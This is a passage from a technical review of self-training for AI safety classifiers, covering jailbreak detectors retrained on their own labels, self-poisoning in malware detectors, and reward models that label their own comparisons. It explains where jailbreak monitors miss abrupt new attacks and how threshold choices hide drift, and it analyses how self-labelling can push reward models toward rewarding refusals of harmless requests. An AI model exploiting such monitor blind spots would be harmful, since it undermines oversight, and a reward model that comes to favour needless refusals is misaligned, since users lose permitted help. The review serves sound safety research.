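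Training on the most uncertain half of the data changed both the amount of data and its quality, and Piet and colleagues report no run on a random half to separate the two effects. They attribute the drop in the score to poisoning by wrong labels. Their other runs partly support that explanation. Cutting the data further to the most uncertain quarter left the score at 97.8%, though it should have kept falling if the amount of data had been the main problem. The score did fall to 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth.

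### What the jailbreak test could not detect

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are copies of 76 originals from a website where users voted on them. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten originals at random, favouring those with many or rapidly growing votes, and combined every copy with a different harmful request. This prevents a detector from memorising the requests, but the rest of the text recurs. Each original appears about 40 times on average, so most of the test consists of attacks that the detector has already processed in another copy.

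How well a detector retrained on its own labels catches a new original depends heavily on how it labels the first few copies. Suppose a new original appears five times in its first week. If the detector catches four copies, the next version trains mostly on correct labels and will probably catch the rest. If it misses four, the next version learns to label the text benign. The paper does not give separate results for first appearances. But a detection rate of 99.7% leaves only about ten missed jailbreaks in nine months, so the detector can't have kept missing any popular original for long. New originals in 2023 evidently resembled the older ones, as the fixed detector's 95.8% also suggests.

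Most of the remaining jailbreaks come from internet forums. Piet and colleagues checked these by hand and discarded role-play written for a single purpose, harmful requests without a jailbreak, and borderline prompts. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes many of the prompts that a detector would flag first if its jailbreak category widened. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, so a detector that had begun to flag all role-play would lose points only for the role-play in WildChat.

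The scoring method can also hide widening. Suppose every jailbreak scores above 0.95 in both March and December. In March, one benign prompt in 1,000 scores above 0.5. By December, 20 in 1,000 do, but only one in 1,000 scores above 0.9. A tester who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and reports a true positive rate of 100% in both months. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 blocks 20 times as many benign prompts in December as in March. Finding the new threshold requires true labels, which an operator who relies on self-labels doesn't have.

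Piet and colleagues plot the fixed detector's false positive rate over time, but for the self-trained one they report only true positive rates at set false positive rates. The only hint of widening is that, with a one-week seed, no threshold could bring the self-trained detector's false positive rate down to 0.1%. At least one benign prompt in 1,000, or about 20 in the whole benchmark, must have scored as high as the most obvious jailbreaks.

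Jailbreaks are also far more common in the benchmark than they may be in real traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the self-trained detector's flags would be wrong even at its best reported rates.

The detector failed when attacks changed abruptly. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from the benchmark. Of the prompts that got a harmful reply from a chatbot, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Self-training could hardly have helped with these, since the detector would have labeled about nine in ten of them benign for the training set.

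A second system, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It takes replies flagged by a separate moderation model, swaps the harmful request in the prompt for ten others, and counts how many types of harm the chatbot produces. Because it tests a prompt's effect on the chatbot, its results don't depend on the detector's past labels. On the benchmark, it was less accurate than the self-trained detector, catching 81.5% of jailbreak attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. When it rechecked everything the self-trained detector had let through, the true positive rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%.

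Even those attacks were not designed to beat this detector, since the study assumes attackers do not know about it.

### Self-poisoning in malware detectors

None of these safety studies tracks a harmful-content classifier's false positives through many rounds of training only on its own labels. The closest measurements come from malware detection, where researchers have tested such loops over several years of data and reported both false positives and false negatives. A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or benign using features such as the permissions an app requests. Its developers face much the same problem as those building jailbreak detectors, because attackers keep changing their programs and expert labels arrive slowly.

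DroidEvolver, published in 2019, was an early attempt to do without new labels. According to *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024), it has five linear models, each of which adds up weighted features, vote on every Android app. When a model disagrees with the weighted vote, DroidEvolver treats that model as outdated and retrains it on the result of the vote.

In a hypothetical case, three of five equally weighted models classify a new kind of malware as benign. The system then treats the two correct models as outdated and retrains them to give the wrong answer. Once all five models agree, disagreement between them can no longer reveal the mistake.

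In 2021 Kan and colleagues tested DroidEvolver with a realistic ratio of benign apps to malware. According to *ADAPT*, they found that its performance fell suddenly and severely, and they traced this to the detector's own wrong labels, a problem they called self-poisoning. Their improved version, DroidEvolver++, updates a model when its agreement with the vote on recent apps falls too low. DroidEvolver++ still deteriorated quickly when it had only its own labels to learn from.

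Self-training caused only part of that failure. Alam and colleagues ran DroidEvolver++ with and without updates on almost two years of Android apps. The updates lowered F1 by 2.65%, but even without them the linear models performed poorly on new malware. DroidEvolver++ reached an average F1 of 23.3%, while a neural network that retrained on its own labels reached 53.8%. Most of that difference must come from the kind of model.

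### Wider on some data, narrower on other data

*ADAPT* compares several self-trained detectors on five datasets and reports their false positive rates and false negative rates (the share of malware a detector misses). The table shows both rates for four of the datasets, as percentages, with the false positive rate first. The test period is 18 months for one Android dataset and five and a half years for the other, 11 months for the Windows data and six weeks for the PDF data. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

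| Detector | Android, Drebin features | Android, APIGraph features | Windows, EMBER | PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, never retrained | 0.66 / 65.6 | 0.97 / 42.7 | 3.58 / 11.4 | 0.14 / 3.17 |
| XGBoost, self-trained with ADAPT | 0.24 / 56.6 | 2.26 / 22.2 | 4.45 / 8.70 | 0.10 / 2.03 |
| XGBoost, retrained on true labels | 0.52 / 41.2 | 0.67 / 17.6 | 3.46 / 10.1 | 0.09 / 1.04 |
| DroidEvolver++ | 7.84 / 47.1 | 0.33 / 65.6 | 24.9 / 22.8 | 19.3 / 0.28 |
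| Adaptive Random Forest | 9.88 / 45.8 | 5.28 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 1.78 | 0.01 / 80.0 |

Adaptive Random Forest, another tree method, updates itself one file at a time. On the Windows data it ended up calling 92% of benign files malware. On the PDF data it flagged almost no benign files but missed 80% of the malware. The same procedure made the malware category extremely wide on one dataset and extremely narrow on the other. DroidEvolver++ also produced a wide category on the PDF data and a narrow one on the APIGraph data. The comparison doesn't include a version of either method without updates, so weak models may account for part of these error rates, but it is hard to believe that a detector flagged nine out of ten benign files from the start of its deployment.

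Much of this was not visible in the F1 scores. Adaptive Random Forest still had an F1 of 69.7% on the Windows data, because slightly more than half of the files were malware, and a detector that flags nearly everything will correctly flag nearly all of those.

*ADAPT* attributes the bad results on the Windows data to self-poisoning and sensitivity to the threshold. The researchers had tuned every method on another Windows dataset and kept the same settings for this one. A self-training loop that works with well-chosen settings can apparently fail badly on new data, and an operator without fresh labels would have trouble noticing.

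The APIGraph column shows the clearest case of moderate widening. Self-training cut XGBoost's false negative rate from 42.7% to 22.2% but more than doubled its false positive rate. Retraining on the true labels reduced both rates, so the extra false positives seem to come from the self-labels rather than from newer apps being harder to classify. The comparison is imperfect because the version retrained on true labels did not use ADAPT's other techniques.

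The APIGraph test set has about 175,000 benign and 13,900 malicious apps, so these rates correspond to roughly 2,850 more malicious apps caught and 2,260 more false alarms. Many operators would accept that tradeoff. If a chatbot classifier's rates changed by the same amounts, then in a million messages of which 1,000 were harmful, it would catch 205 more harmful messages and flag almost 12,900 more harmless ones.

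### A lower threshold for malware

The widening follows from how the method selects self-labels. ADAPT sets separate confidence thresholds for the two classes and adjusts them every month. For malware, the threshold is

$$\tau_m^{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\mu_m+(1-\lambda)\,\tau_m$$

where $\tau_m$ is a base threshold, $\mu_m$ is the average confidence of that month's malware predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average counts. If $\tau_m$ is 0.70, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The detector accepts less certain malware labels just when it has become less certain.

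The best base thresholds on the APIGraph data were between 0.63 and 0.70 for malware and between 0.96 and 0.98 for benign apps, so benign apps mislabeled as malware were much more common in training than malware mislabeled as benign. The problem grew over time, especially after the fourth year. A ten-month test on jailbreaks might be too short to reveal this kind of drift.

*ADAPT* defends the low threshold by arguing that benign developers have no reason to evade detection, so even a doubtful malware prediction is useful. Alam and colleagues similarly argue that false positives are rare, so a malware prediction is likely to be correct. But that likelihood depends on how common malware is. About 4% of apps in the Drebin test set are malicious. With the rates in the table, the XGBoost detector that was never retrained would raise about 133 false alarms for every 283 correct ones, so nearly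 a third of its malware labels would be wrong.

The low threshold has the intended effect. When the researchers used one high threshold for both classes, a neural network's false positive rate over the first six months of the APIGraph test fell from 0.66% to 0.50%, but its false negative rate rose from 21.4% to 25.1%. A low threshold also doesn't necessarily widen the category in the long run. Over the whole test, self-training lowered the neural network's false positive rate from 1.67% to 0.81% and its false negative rate from 49.9% to 29.4%, although it too had trained on many wrong malware labels. *ADAPT* suggests that neural networks tolerate such noise better.

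The MORPH method of Alam and colleagues favours malware in a different way, by making half of the self-labels malware, however rare malware is. Each month it randomly picks apps that the network classifies as malware with a confidence above 0.6, and an equal number of the apps that the network classifies as benign with the highest confidence. Every training batch also contains as many human-labelled apps as self-labelled ones, which should limit the damage from wrong labels.

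Self-training reduced the false negative rate by 14.78% on the Android data and by 5.74% on the Windows data. In the Windows test, performance dropped in January 2018 because the files from that year had been chosen for being hard to classify, but the self-trained network recovered over the following months. The Android test showed slight signs of self-poisoning towards the end.

Alam and colleagues also limited the human-labelled Windows malware to a few of its most common families (groups of related programs). This resembles a safety category with too few kinds of seed example. With five families, self-training improved F1 by 36.6% over a fixed network, mostly by finding malware the fixed network missed. In the later months it also raised more false alarms than the fixed network. The category had to widen to cover families missing from the seeds, and it took in some benign programs too.

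How far a detector can extend its category on its own depends on the number of examples. The Windows data contain about 100 times as much malware per month as the Android data. Alam and colleagues think self-training worked better on the Windows data for this reason, because with many variants the network is likely to label at least a few members of a new family correctly. If it labels none correctly, it has no correct examples of the family to learn from, and they conclude that only human labels can help. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *ADAPT* assumes mostly gradual change, whereas Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, call changes in malware often abrupt and unpredictable.

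All of these methods used some later human labels. *ADAPT* reports trying 200 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, using labelled files from before the test period, and Alam and colleagues chose their threshold with six months of labelled Android data. An operator with only the seed labels would have to guess the settings and threshold.

### Keeping the seeds and discarding old self-labels

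Adaptive Random Forest and DroidEvolver++ also both update without returning to their original training data. The other self-trained detectors in the comparison keep the human labels, and none of them came close to flagging 92% of benign files, but they still drifted. MORSE, a neural network, had a false positive rate of 4.50% on the Drebin data, compared with 0.57% for a similar network without retraining. Insomnia, in which two models learn from each other, missed 15.4% of malicious PDF files, while fixed versions of its two models missed between 3% and 4.3%.

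*ADAPT* reports a more direct test, in which an XGBoost detector learned only from its own labels after its first training. In the first year of the Drebin test, its F1 was only 1.76% lower than that of the version that kept the human-labeled seed data, and well above the fixed detector's. On the APIGraph data, it barely beat the fixed detector over the first 18 months. Over a longer period, its average F1 fell to 61.2%, below the fixed detector's 66.5% over the whole test. Human labels evidently continue to help long after the programs they describe are out of date.

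Another option is to throw away each month's self-labels after one use. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) does this for Windows malware. Every update starts from the same human-labelled files, collected between March and May 2024, and adds self-labels only for the most recent month.

1. Train a model on the labelled files and the new, unlabelled ones together. It learns to classify the labelled files using features that look alike in both sets, then labels the new files.
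2. Keep a self-label only if its confidence is at least 95% and the file is not an outlier among the files with the same label.
3. Train a separate detector on the human labels and the remaining self-labels.

The next update does not use this detector or its training labels, so a mistake made in July cannot cause another in August. Each round still has errors, but they cannot compound from one round to the next.

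The filter in step 2 raised the accuracy of the self-labels from 79.8% to 88.2% and kept 61% of the files. By these averages, it removed about two thirds of the wrong labels and one third of the correct ones. Almost 12% of the remaining labels were wrong, even though all had passed a threshold of 95%. The final detector was up to 12.6% more accurate than one that never adapted, and at most 4% less accurate than one trained on true labels for every month.

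These accuracies do not show whether the malware category widened or narrowed. The experiment was also easier than real use would be, because a detector would have met few new kinds of benign program to mistake for malware. Between a quarter and a half of the malware families were new each month, but the benign files had no dates, and Li and Bertino assumed that benign software stayed much the same over the period.

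Li and Bertino also found that, across their three datasets, the method worked best when every class had at least 244 files in the new data. If a moderation classifier needed that many examples per class, and self-harm made up 0.04% of prompts, as in OpenAI's sample, each update would require about 610,000 prompts.

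## Reward models retrained on a fixed pool of comparisons

The category that can drift in a reward model is "the better response". People labeling the seed comparisons may be thinking of helpfulness or harmlessness, but the responses they prefer often share other features, such as length, politeness or caution. The category drifts when the model starts to reward a feature that the seed comparisons were not meant to reward. The model may then score a long answer above a short one of the same quality, or a refusal above a useful answer to a harmless question.

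In the studies below, developers retrain the reward model on responses they collected beforehand. No attacker adapts to the model, so drift has to come from the labels and the choice of examples.

### How one wrong label changes the scores

Suppose a reward model uses only two features, helpfulness $h$ and length $\ell$ in hundreds of words:

$$r = w_h h + w_\ell\,\ell, \qquad w_h = 1,\quad w_\ell = 0.5$$

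Response A is one point more helpful than response B, but B is 500 words longer. B therefore scores 1.5 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it an 82% chance of being the better response. If the developer accepts self-labels with a confidence of at least 80%, B enters the training set as the winner. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(r_B-r_A)\big)\,(\text{features of B}-\text{features of A})$$

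With $\eta = 0.1$, $w_h$ falls to 0.98 and $w_\ell$ rises to 0.59. B's lead grows from 1.5 to 1.97 points, and the model's confidence in the wrong answer rises to 88%.

The label also affects pairs that the model had ranked correctly. Before the step, a response that was one point less helpful had to be 200 words longer to get the same score. After the step, 166 extra words are enough, so a response that is one point less helpful but 180 words longer now wrongly scores higher.

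A human label on the first pair would have moved the weights in the opposite direction and about 4.5 times as far, cutting $w_\ell$ from 0.5 to 0.09. One human correction of a confident mistake can therefore outweigh several self-labels, but a large pool may contain many more. Real training takes much smaller steps, and a neural network has no single weight for length, but a wrong label pushes its scores in the same direction as in this example.

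### Semi-supervised reward modelling

He et al. tried self-training on three reward models. Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, started with human labels for a quarter of a pool of 700,000 comparisons. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, started with labels for a sixteenth of the pool. PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, was already a reward model and received only unlabelled pairs from another dataset, with no new human labels.

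Gemma and Llama do not score each response separately. They read the prompt $x$ and both responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and answer A or B. The developer accepts the answer as a self-label if

$$\max_{y\in\{A,B\}} \pi(y \mid x, a_1, a_2) \ge 0.8$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. In a Bradley-Terry model, this would require a gap of at least 1.39 points between the scores.

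After each round, He and colleagues discarded the old self-labels, labelled the whole pool again, and retrained on the human labels and the accepted self-labels. In their pseudocode, each round continues training the previous round's model, but they report in the appendix that they restarted from the original model every round to avoid overfitting. A wrong self-label can therefore affect the next round only by changing how the model trained on it labels the pool.

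The table shows accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model and training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 52.5 | 50.0 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| Gemma, a quarter of the human labels | 90.8 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemma, round 1 | 95.3 | 37.1 | 47.7 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
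| Gemma, round 2 | 94.4 | 37.1 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Gemma, round 3 | 94.4 | 35.7 | 53.8 | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma, all human labels | 95.0 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama, untrained | 44.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama, a sixteenth of the human labels | 96.1 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Llama, round 1 | 97.8 | 52.9 | 74.0 | 91.3 | 79.0 |
| Llama, round 2 | 96.7 | 64.0 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 82.8 |
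| Llama, round 3 | 98.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama, all human labels | 98.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| PairRM, as released | 90.2 | 53.3 | 39.8 | 48.8 | 58.0 |
| PairRM, round 1 | 93.0 | 43.2 | 84.1 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| PairRM, round 2 | 92.5 | 38.4 | 86.5 | 58.6 | 69.0 |
| PairRM, round 3 | 91.5 | 43.0 | 88.9 | 57.1 | 70.1 |

Self-training raised the average by 10 points for Gemma and 15 for Llama, compared with training on the same human labels alone. A Llama model trained on a quarter of the human labels, without self-training, averaged 83.7%. For Llama, three rounds of self-labels helped about as much as quadrupling the number of human labels.

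The best hint of drift is in the Chat Hard column. He and colleagues say that the Chat category favours long responses and Chat Hard favours short ones, so a model that learns to prefer longer responses improves on Chat and gets worse on Chat Hard. Gemma's entire loss in Chat Hard, from 50% to 36%, came during the initial training on human labels. Self-training didn't make this much worse, but neither self-training nor training on all the human labels repaired it.

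Self-labels alone caused PairRM's Chat Hard accuracy to fall from 53.3% to 43.0%, while its average rose by 12 points. If the length explanation is right, PairRM learned from its own labels to prefer longer responses. But He and colleagues did not compare the lengths of the responses it preferred, so another feature could be responsible.

PairRM's rise in Safety is harder to explain. Its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 84.1% in one round, although every label came from a model that had been wrong on 60% of the benchmark's safety pairs. He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training lacked safety data and that the new pool began to supply it. But from unlabelled pairs a model can learn only what such responses look like, not which is better. Perhaps the pairs in the pool were easier than those in the benchmark. Or PairRM may have learned a feature that happens to coincide with the benchmark's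 right answers, as refusal often would.

He and colleagues also checked Gemma's calibration. It was underconfident after the supervised start, but after three rounds its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, especially at high confidence. This is the opposite of the confirmation bias that Arazo and colleagues found in image classifiers. But the check pooled all response types, so it can't show whether the confidence was also justified for long answers or refusals. He and colleagues concede that a weak start could spread errors through training and say that the threshold substantially mitigates this risk, but they report no runs with other thresholds, so the size of its effect is unknown.

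In a final test, GPT-4 gave an average score of 2.29 to answers from a chatbot trained on the self-trained Gemma's preferences, compared with 1.76 when the preferences came from the Gemma model trained only on human labels. The gain is useful, but this test would not reveal a bias towards length if GPT-4 itself favoured long answers.

### Majority votes and written reasons

A reward model can also write out its reasons before it names the better response. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained one with 8 billion parameters on a million labelled comparisons and then on three batches of unlabelled ones. For each pair $s$, they ran the model several times, took the majority verdict, and kept it if the model's confidence was high enough:

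$$\hat l=\text{majority}(l_1,\dots,l_k), \qquad \text{keep if } \pi(\hat l\mid s)\ge\tau$$

The paper gives no value for $\tau$. In practice, Wang and colleagues started each round with 750,000 pairs, removed overlong and badly formatted ones, and kept the 500,000 with the highest confidence. The confidence filter therefore kept at least two thirds of the pairs that reached it, however doubtful their labels were.

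A second model, trained on 40,500 examples with human-written explanations, then wrote a reason for each label. Because it is given the label and trained to justify it, it will also write a justification for a wrong label. Wang and colleagues choose among several drafts by how specific they are to the pair, which does not test whether the label is correct.

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect differences in content despite differences in style, the finished model scored 85.7%. A model trained on the same million labels, with no written reasons and no unlabelled data, scored 79.2%. A version that self-trained without written reasons scored 80.4%, so only a small part of the gain seems to come from the self-labels. The score was 84.1% when the reward model, rather than the second model, wrote the reasons.

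Wang and colleagues varied how many pairs the confidence filter kept. Accuracy peaked at 500,000 pairs per round on both benchmarks and was lower at 300,000 and 700,000. They attribute the drop at 700,000 to noise from low-confidence labels, which is consistent with wrong self-labels doing harm.

### Labels with a memory

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, went further and used no labelled seed set at all. They started from general-purpose language models that could already compare responses. For each pair, the model writes eight critiques, each ending in a verdict $y_j$, which is $-1$ if it prefers the first response and $+1$ if it prefers the second. The self-label combines these verdicts with the labels $E$ that the same pair received earlier in training:

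$$\hat y=\text{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j+\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E} e\Big)$$

If the sum is zero, the pair has no effect on training. Otherwise, reinforcement learning rewards critiques whose verdict matches the label and penalises the rest. This formula follows the paper's pseudocode; the corresponding equation in the text divides the sum of earlier labels by a number that is one too small.

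The memory prevents sudden changes, but it can also preserve an early mistake. Suppose the first label for a pair was wrongly $+1$, and in the next round seven of the eight critiques prefer the first response. Their average is $-0.75$ and the memory contributes $+1$, so the sum is $+0.25$ and the wrong label stays. Even a unanimous vote would only bring the sum to zero.

In the experiments, the memory helped much more than it hurt. The table shows the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five benchmarks.

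| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5 |
| Full ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| Without the memory | 70.4 |
| Without the current votes | 72.3 |
| Without the extra reward for similar critiques | 72.2 |

Without the memory, self-training left the model slightly worse than no training. Without the current votes, the formula keeps each pair's first label permanently, so the model in effect learns from its own starting version. This worked better than using only the current votes, but combining them with the memory worked best.

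Across four models, ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points. But ConsistRM also gives a small bonus to critiques that resemble the others, and the comparison model did not receive this bonus, so the gain does not mean that ConsistRM's self-labels were better than human ones. Without the bonus, Qwen3 did slightly worse with self-labels than with human labels.

The accuracy of the self-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Liang and colleagues then used the human labels to find the wrong self-labels, about 9.5% of the data in the later stages, and retrained without them. The average hardly changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the remaining mistakes did no measurable harm at this level of accuracy.

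Human labels helped choose the training data, although the paper claims to do without human annotation. Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, leaving about 12,000 pairs for this model. An operator without labels could only remove all pairs with unanimous verdicts, which would discard the pairs on which all eight verdicts were wrong along with the easy ones.

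### Labels for single responses

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models for individual users. In most of the tests, each user has compared only a few dozen pairs of responses. The unlabelled pool contains single responses, so the model has to predict whether each one is good without comparing it with another.

Ordinary comparisons do not teach a model to do this. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 9 and 8 for one prompt, and 2 and 1 for another. Both rankings are correct, but no threshold separates the two preferred responses from the two rejected ones. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero:

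$$\lambda\left(\frac{r^++r^-}{2}\right)^2$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. They call this centring. For each user $u$, they then fit a curve $f_u$ that converts a score into the probability that a response with that score was the preferred one. The self-label $z$ is

$$z=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_u(r)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{if } f_u(r)<1-\tau\end{cases}$$

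and they discard everything in between. The threshold $\tau$ ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the dataset.

Only human-labelled or simulated comparisons enter $f_u$, so self-labels cannot directly inflate the probabilities used to select the next self-labels. But the model has also trained on those comparisons, and models usually separate their training examples better than new ones, so the curve may still be overconfident.

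Each round retrains a small scoring layer from random weights, which removes what the layer learned from earlier self-labels. The language model underneath stays fixed, so any bias in its features would remain.

The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly for users in the original training set. HelpSteer2 uses simulated users based on human ratings, and Reddit uses real people's choices between summaries.

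| Training | HelpSteer2, similar users | HelpSteer2, more varied users | Reddit, 100 labels per user | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Labelled pairs with centring | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Self-labels without centring | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Self-labels with centring | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Adding self-labels lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised them by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. Centring made almost no difference before self-training began, so a developer could not have told which version would deteriorate just from how well the first model ranked pairs.

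The explanation is plausible but only partly confirmed. On HelpSteer2, centring raised the precision of the most confident tenth of candidate self-labels by 2.2 points. On Reddit, where centring mattered most, precision fell by an estimated 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The comparison also kept the restart unchanged, so it does not show how much that safeguard contributes.

Self-training helped less when the unlabelled responses differed from the labelled ones. In a test with a fifth of the labels deliberately flipped, it gained 3.2 points when both sets came from the same language models, but only 0.7 when the unlabelled responses came from two other models.

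### Confidence that accuracy does not measure

All these methods rely on the reward model's confidence, which benchmarks that count correct rankings do not measure. Human disagreement makes the problem worse because it limits how confident a reward model should be. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 500 pairs of musical recordings. The annotators agreed with the original labels on about 75% of the pairs, both for musical quality and for how well the music followed the prompt.

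Suppose a reward model always picks the more popular recording, and people agree with it on 75% of pairs. Its average loss is 0.56 if it gives its choices a probability of 75%, 0.79 at 95%, and 1.16 at 99%. Its accuracy is 75% in all three cases. But if self-labels are accepted only above a threshold of 0.8, none would be accepted at 75%, while all would be accepted at 95% or 99%, and people would disagree with a quarter of them.

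Label smoothing is a common remedy for overconfidence. The developer trains the model to give the winner a probability such as 90% instead of 100%. The loss is then lowest when the winner's score leads by 2.2 points, whereas with an ordinary label it keeps falling as the lead grows. Smoothing limits how far a wrong self-label can push two scores apart, but the label still pushes them in the wrong direction.

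Ma and colleagues train their own reward model in two stages, first on pairs labelled by another model, Qwen3-Omni, and then on human labels. Consistency checks reduced the model-labelled pairs from 130,000 to 110,000. This is not self-training, since the first-stage labels come from a separate model, but Karisani's classifiers also worked best when they trained on human labels last.

### Biases that an average can hide

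Liang and colleagues measured the model's tendency to prefer a response because of its position. They counted a verdict as correct only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. On two benchmarks, the smaller Qwen3 model averaged 59.9% before training, 61.3% after training on human labels and 65.2% after self-training. So self-training can also reduce a bias, at least when the method can detect it by comparing the model's own answers. A preference for long or cautious responses would be consistent across critiques and rounds, so ConsistRM would have no signal for correcting it.

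Wang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of answer length. They trained chatbots with different reward models and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of a standard system. The chatbot trained with GRAM-R² won 15.6% of comparisons, or 13.8% after a correction for length. The chatbot whose reward model was trained only on the labelled comparisons won 11.6%, or 10.2% after the correction. Longer answers therefore do not explain most of GRAM-R²'s advantage. But the test measures the chatbots' answers rather than the reward models' preferences, and it does not separate the effect of the self-labels from that of the written reasons.

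There is even less evidence about caution. He et al. and Wang et al. each report a single Safety score, while Liang et al. report only overall scores for benchmarks that include safety. None of them separates harmful requests, which a chatbot should refuse, from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Xu et al. use four datasets in their main tests, none of which is about safety.

Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.2% on Safety, compared with 88.6% for the model trained only on labelled comparisons. A smaller model's score fell slightly, from 95.9% to 95.5%, but that model learned from the larger one's labels rather than its own. Neither result shows whether the model had come to score refusals higher in general.

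Suppose a safety benchmark has 100 pairs, and refusing is right in 80 of them. Before self-training, a reward model prefers the refusal in 40 of those 80 pairs and the useful answer in 18 of the other 20, for a score of 58%. After self-training, it gets 78 of the 80 right but only 8 of the 20, for a score of 86%. The score rises by 28 points even though the model now prefers refusal for 12 of the 20 harmless requests, up from two.

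## Models that judge the responses they are trained on

Relabelling a fixed pool of responses can change which response is labelled better, but not which responses are in the pool. If a tenth of them refuse a harmless request, a tenth still will after any number of rounds, even if the reward model has come to score refusals higher. The proportion changes when developers train a chatbot on the reward model's judgments and use that chatbot to generate the next round's responses, because the chatbot learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

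In the fully closed version of this loop, one language model does both jobs:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The same model scores them.
3. The best and worst responses to a prompt form a preference pair.
4. Training makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable.
5. The updated model returns to step 1, where it writes and judges the next responses.

With a fixed pool, step 1 happens only once, before the loop begins.

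### How a constant bias changes the data

Developers usually maximise the judge's score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the previous chatbot. The best new chatbot then gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the previous chatbot and $r$ the judge's score. Suppose the judge scores refusals of harmless requests $0.69\beta$ higher than useful answers. Each round then doubles the odds of a refusal. The table gives the share of refusals in the training data, in per cent.

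| Round | Fixed pool | Chatbot's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 31 |
| 3 | 10 | 47 |
| 4 | 10 | 64 |

The judge's mistake stays the same size in every round unless the judge also trains on its own verdicts. In that case the mistake can grow, which makes refusals spread faster.

The drift also removes the examples that could reverse it. If the chatbot writes four responses per prompt and refuses half the time, 88% of prompts have both a refusal and an answer to compare. Once it refuses 99% of the time, only 4% do, so even a corrected judge would have few useful answers to reward.

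*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a paper from 2026, defines a judge with no standard of its own. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the response's log-probability under the current model as the score:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

With this score and $\beta = 1$, the formula above squares the odds in every round. A response that starts with a probability of 60% against a single alternative rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% in three rounds. The calculation is the same whichever response is better, so the loop makes the model more reliable if it first favoured the better response, and makes the mistake almost permanent if it favoured the worse one.

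Training a chatbot for too long on a reward model's scores can also distort its responses, even if the reward model is never retrained. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic had a language model compare responses according to written principles, trained a reward model on its judgments of harmlessness, and trained a chatbot on the reward model's scores. They reported that over-trained chatbots responded too harshly to harmful requests or added boilerplate reassurance to most of their answers. The reward model had apparently scored such language too highly for harmlessness. Because the reward model stayed fixed, training the chatbot to get high scores was enough to cause the problem.

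### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on its own judgements of its own responses. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to judge answers, which they had checked against human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times on a five-point scale for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They then trained the model to prefer the response with the highest average score to the one with the lowest, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

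AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate on this benchmark was 9.9% after training on the human examples, 15.4% after one self-rewarding round and 20.4% after two. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. They also report that the model became better at judging responses, though they expect this improvement to level off.

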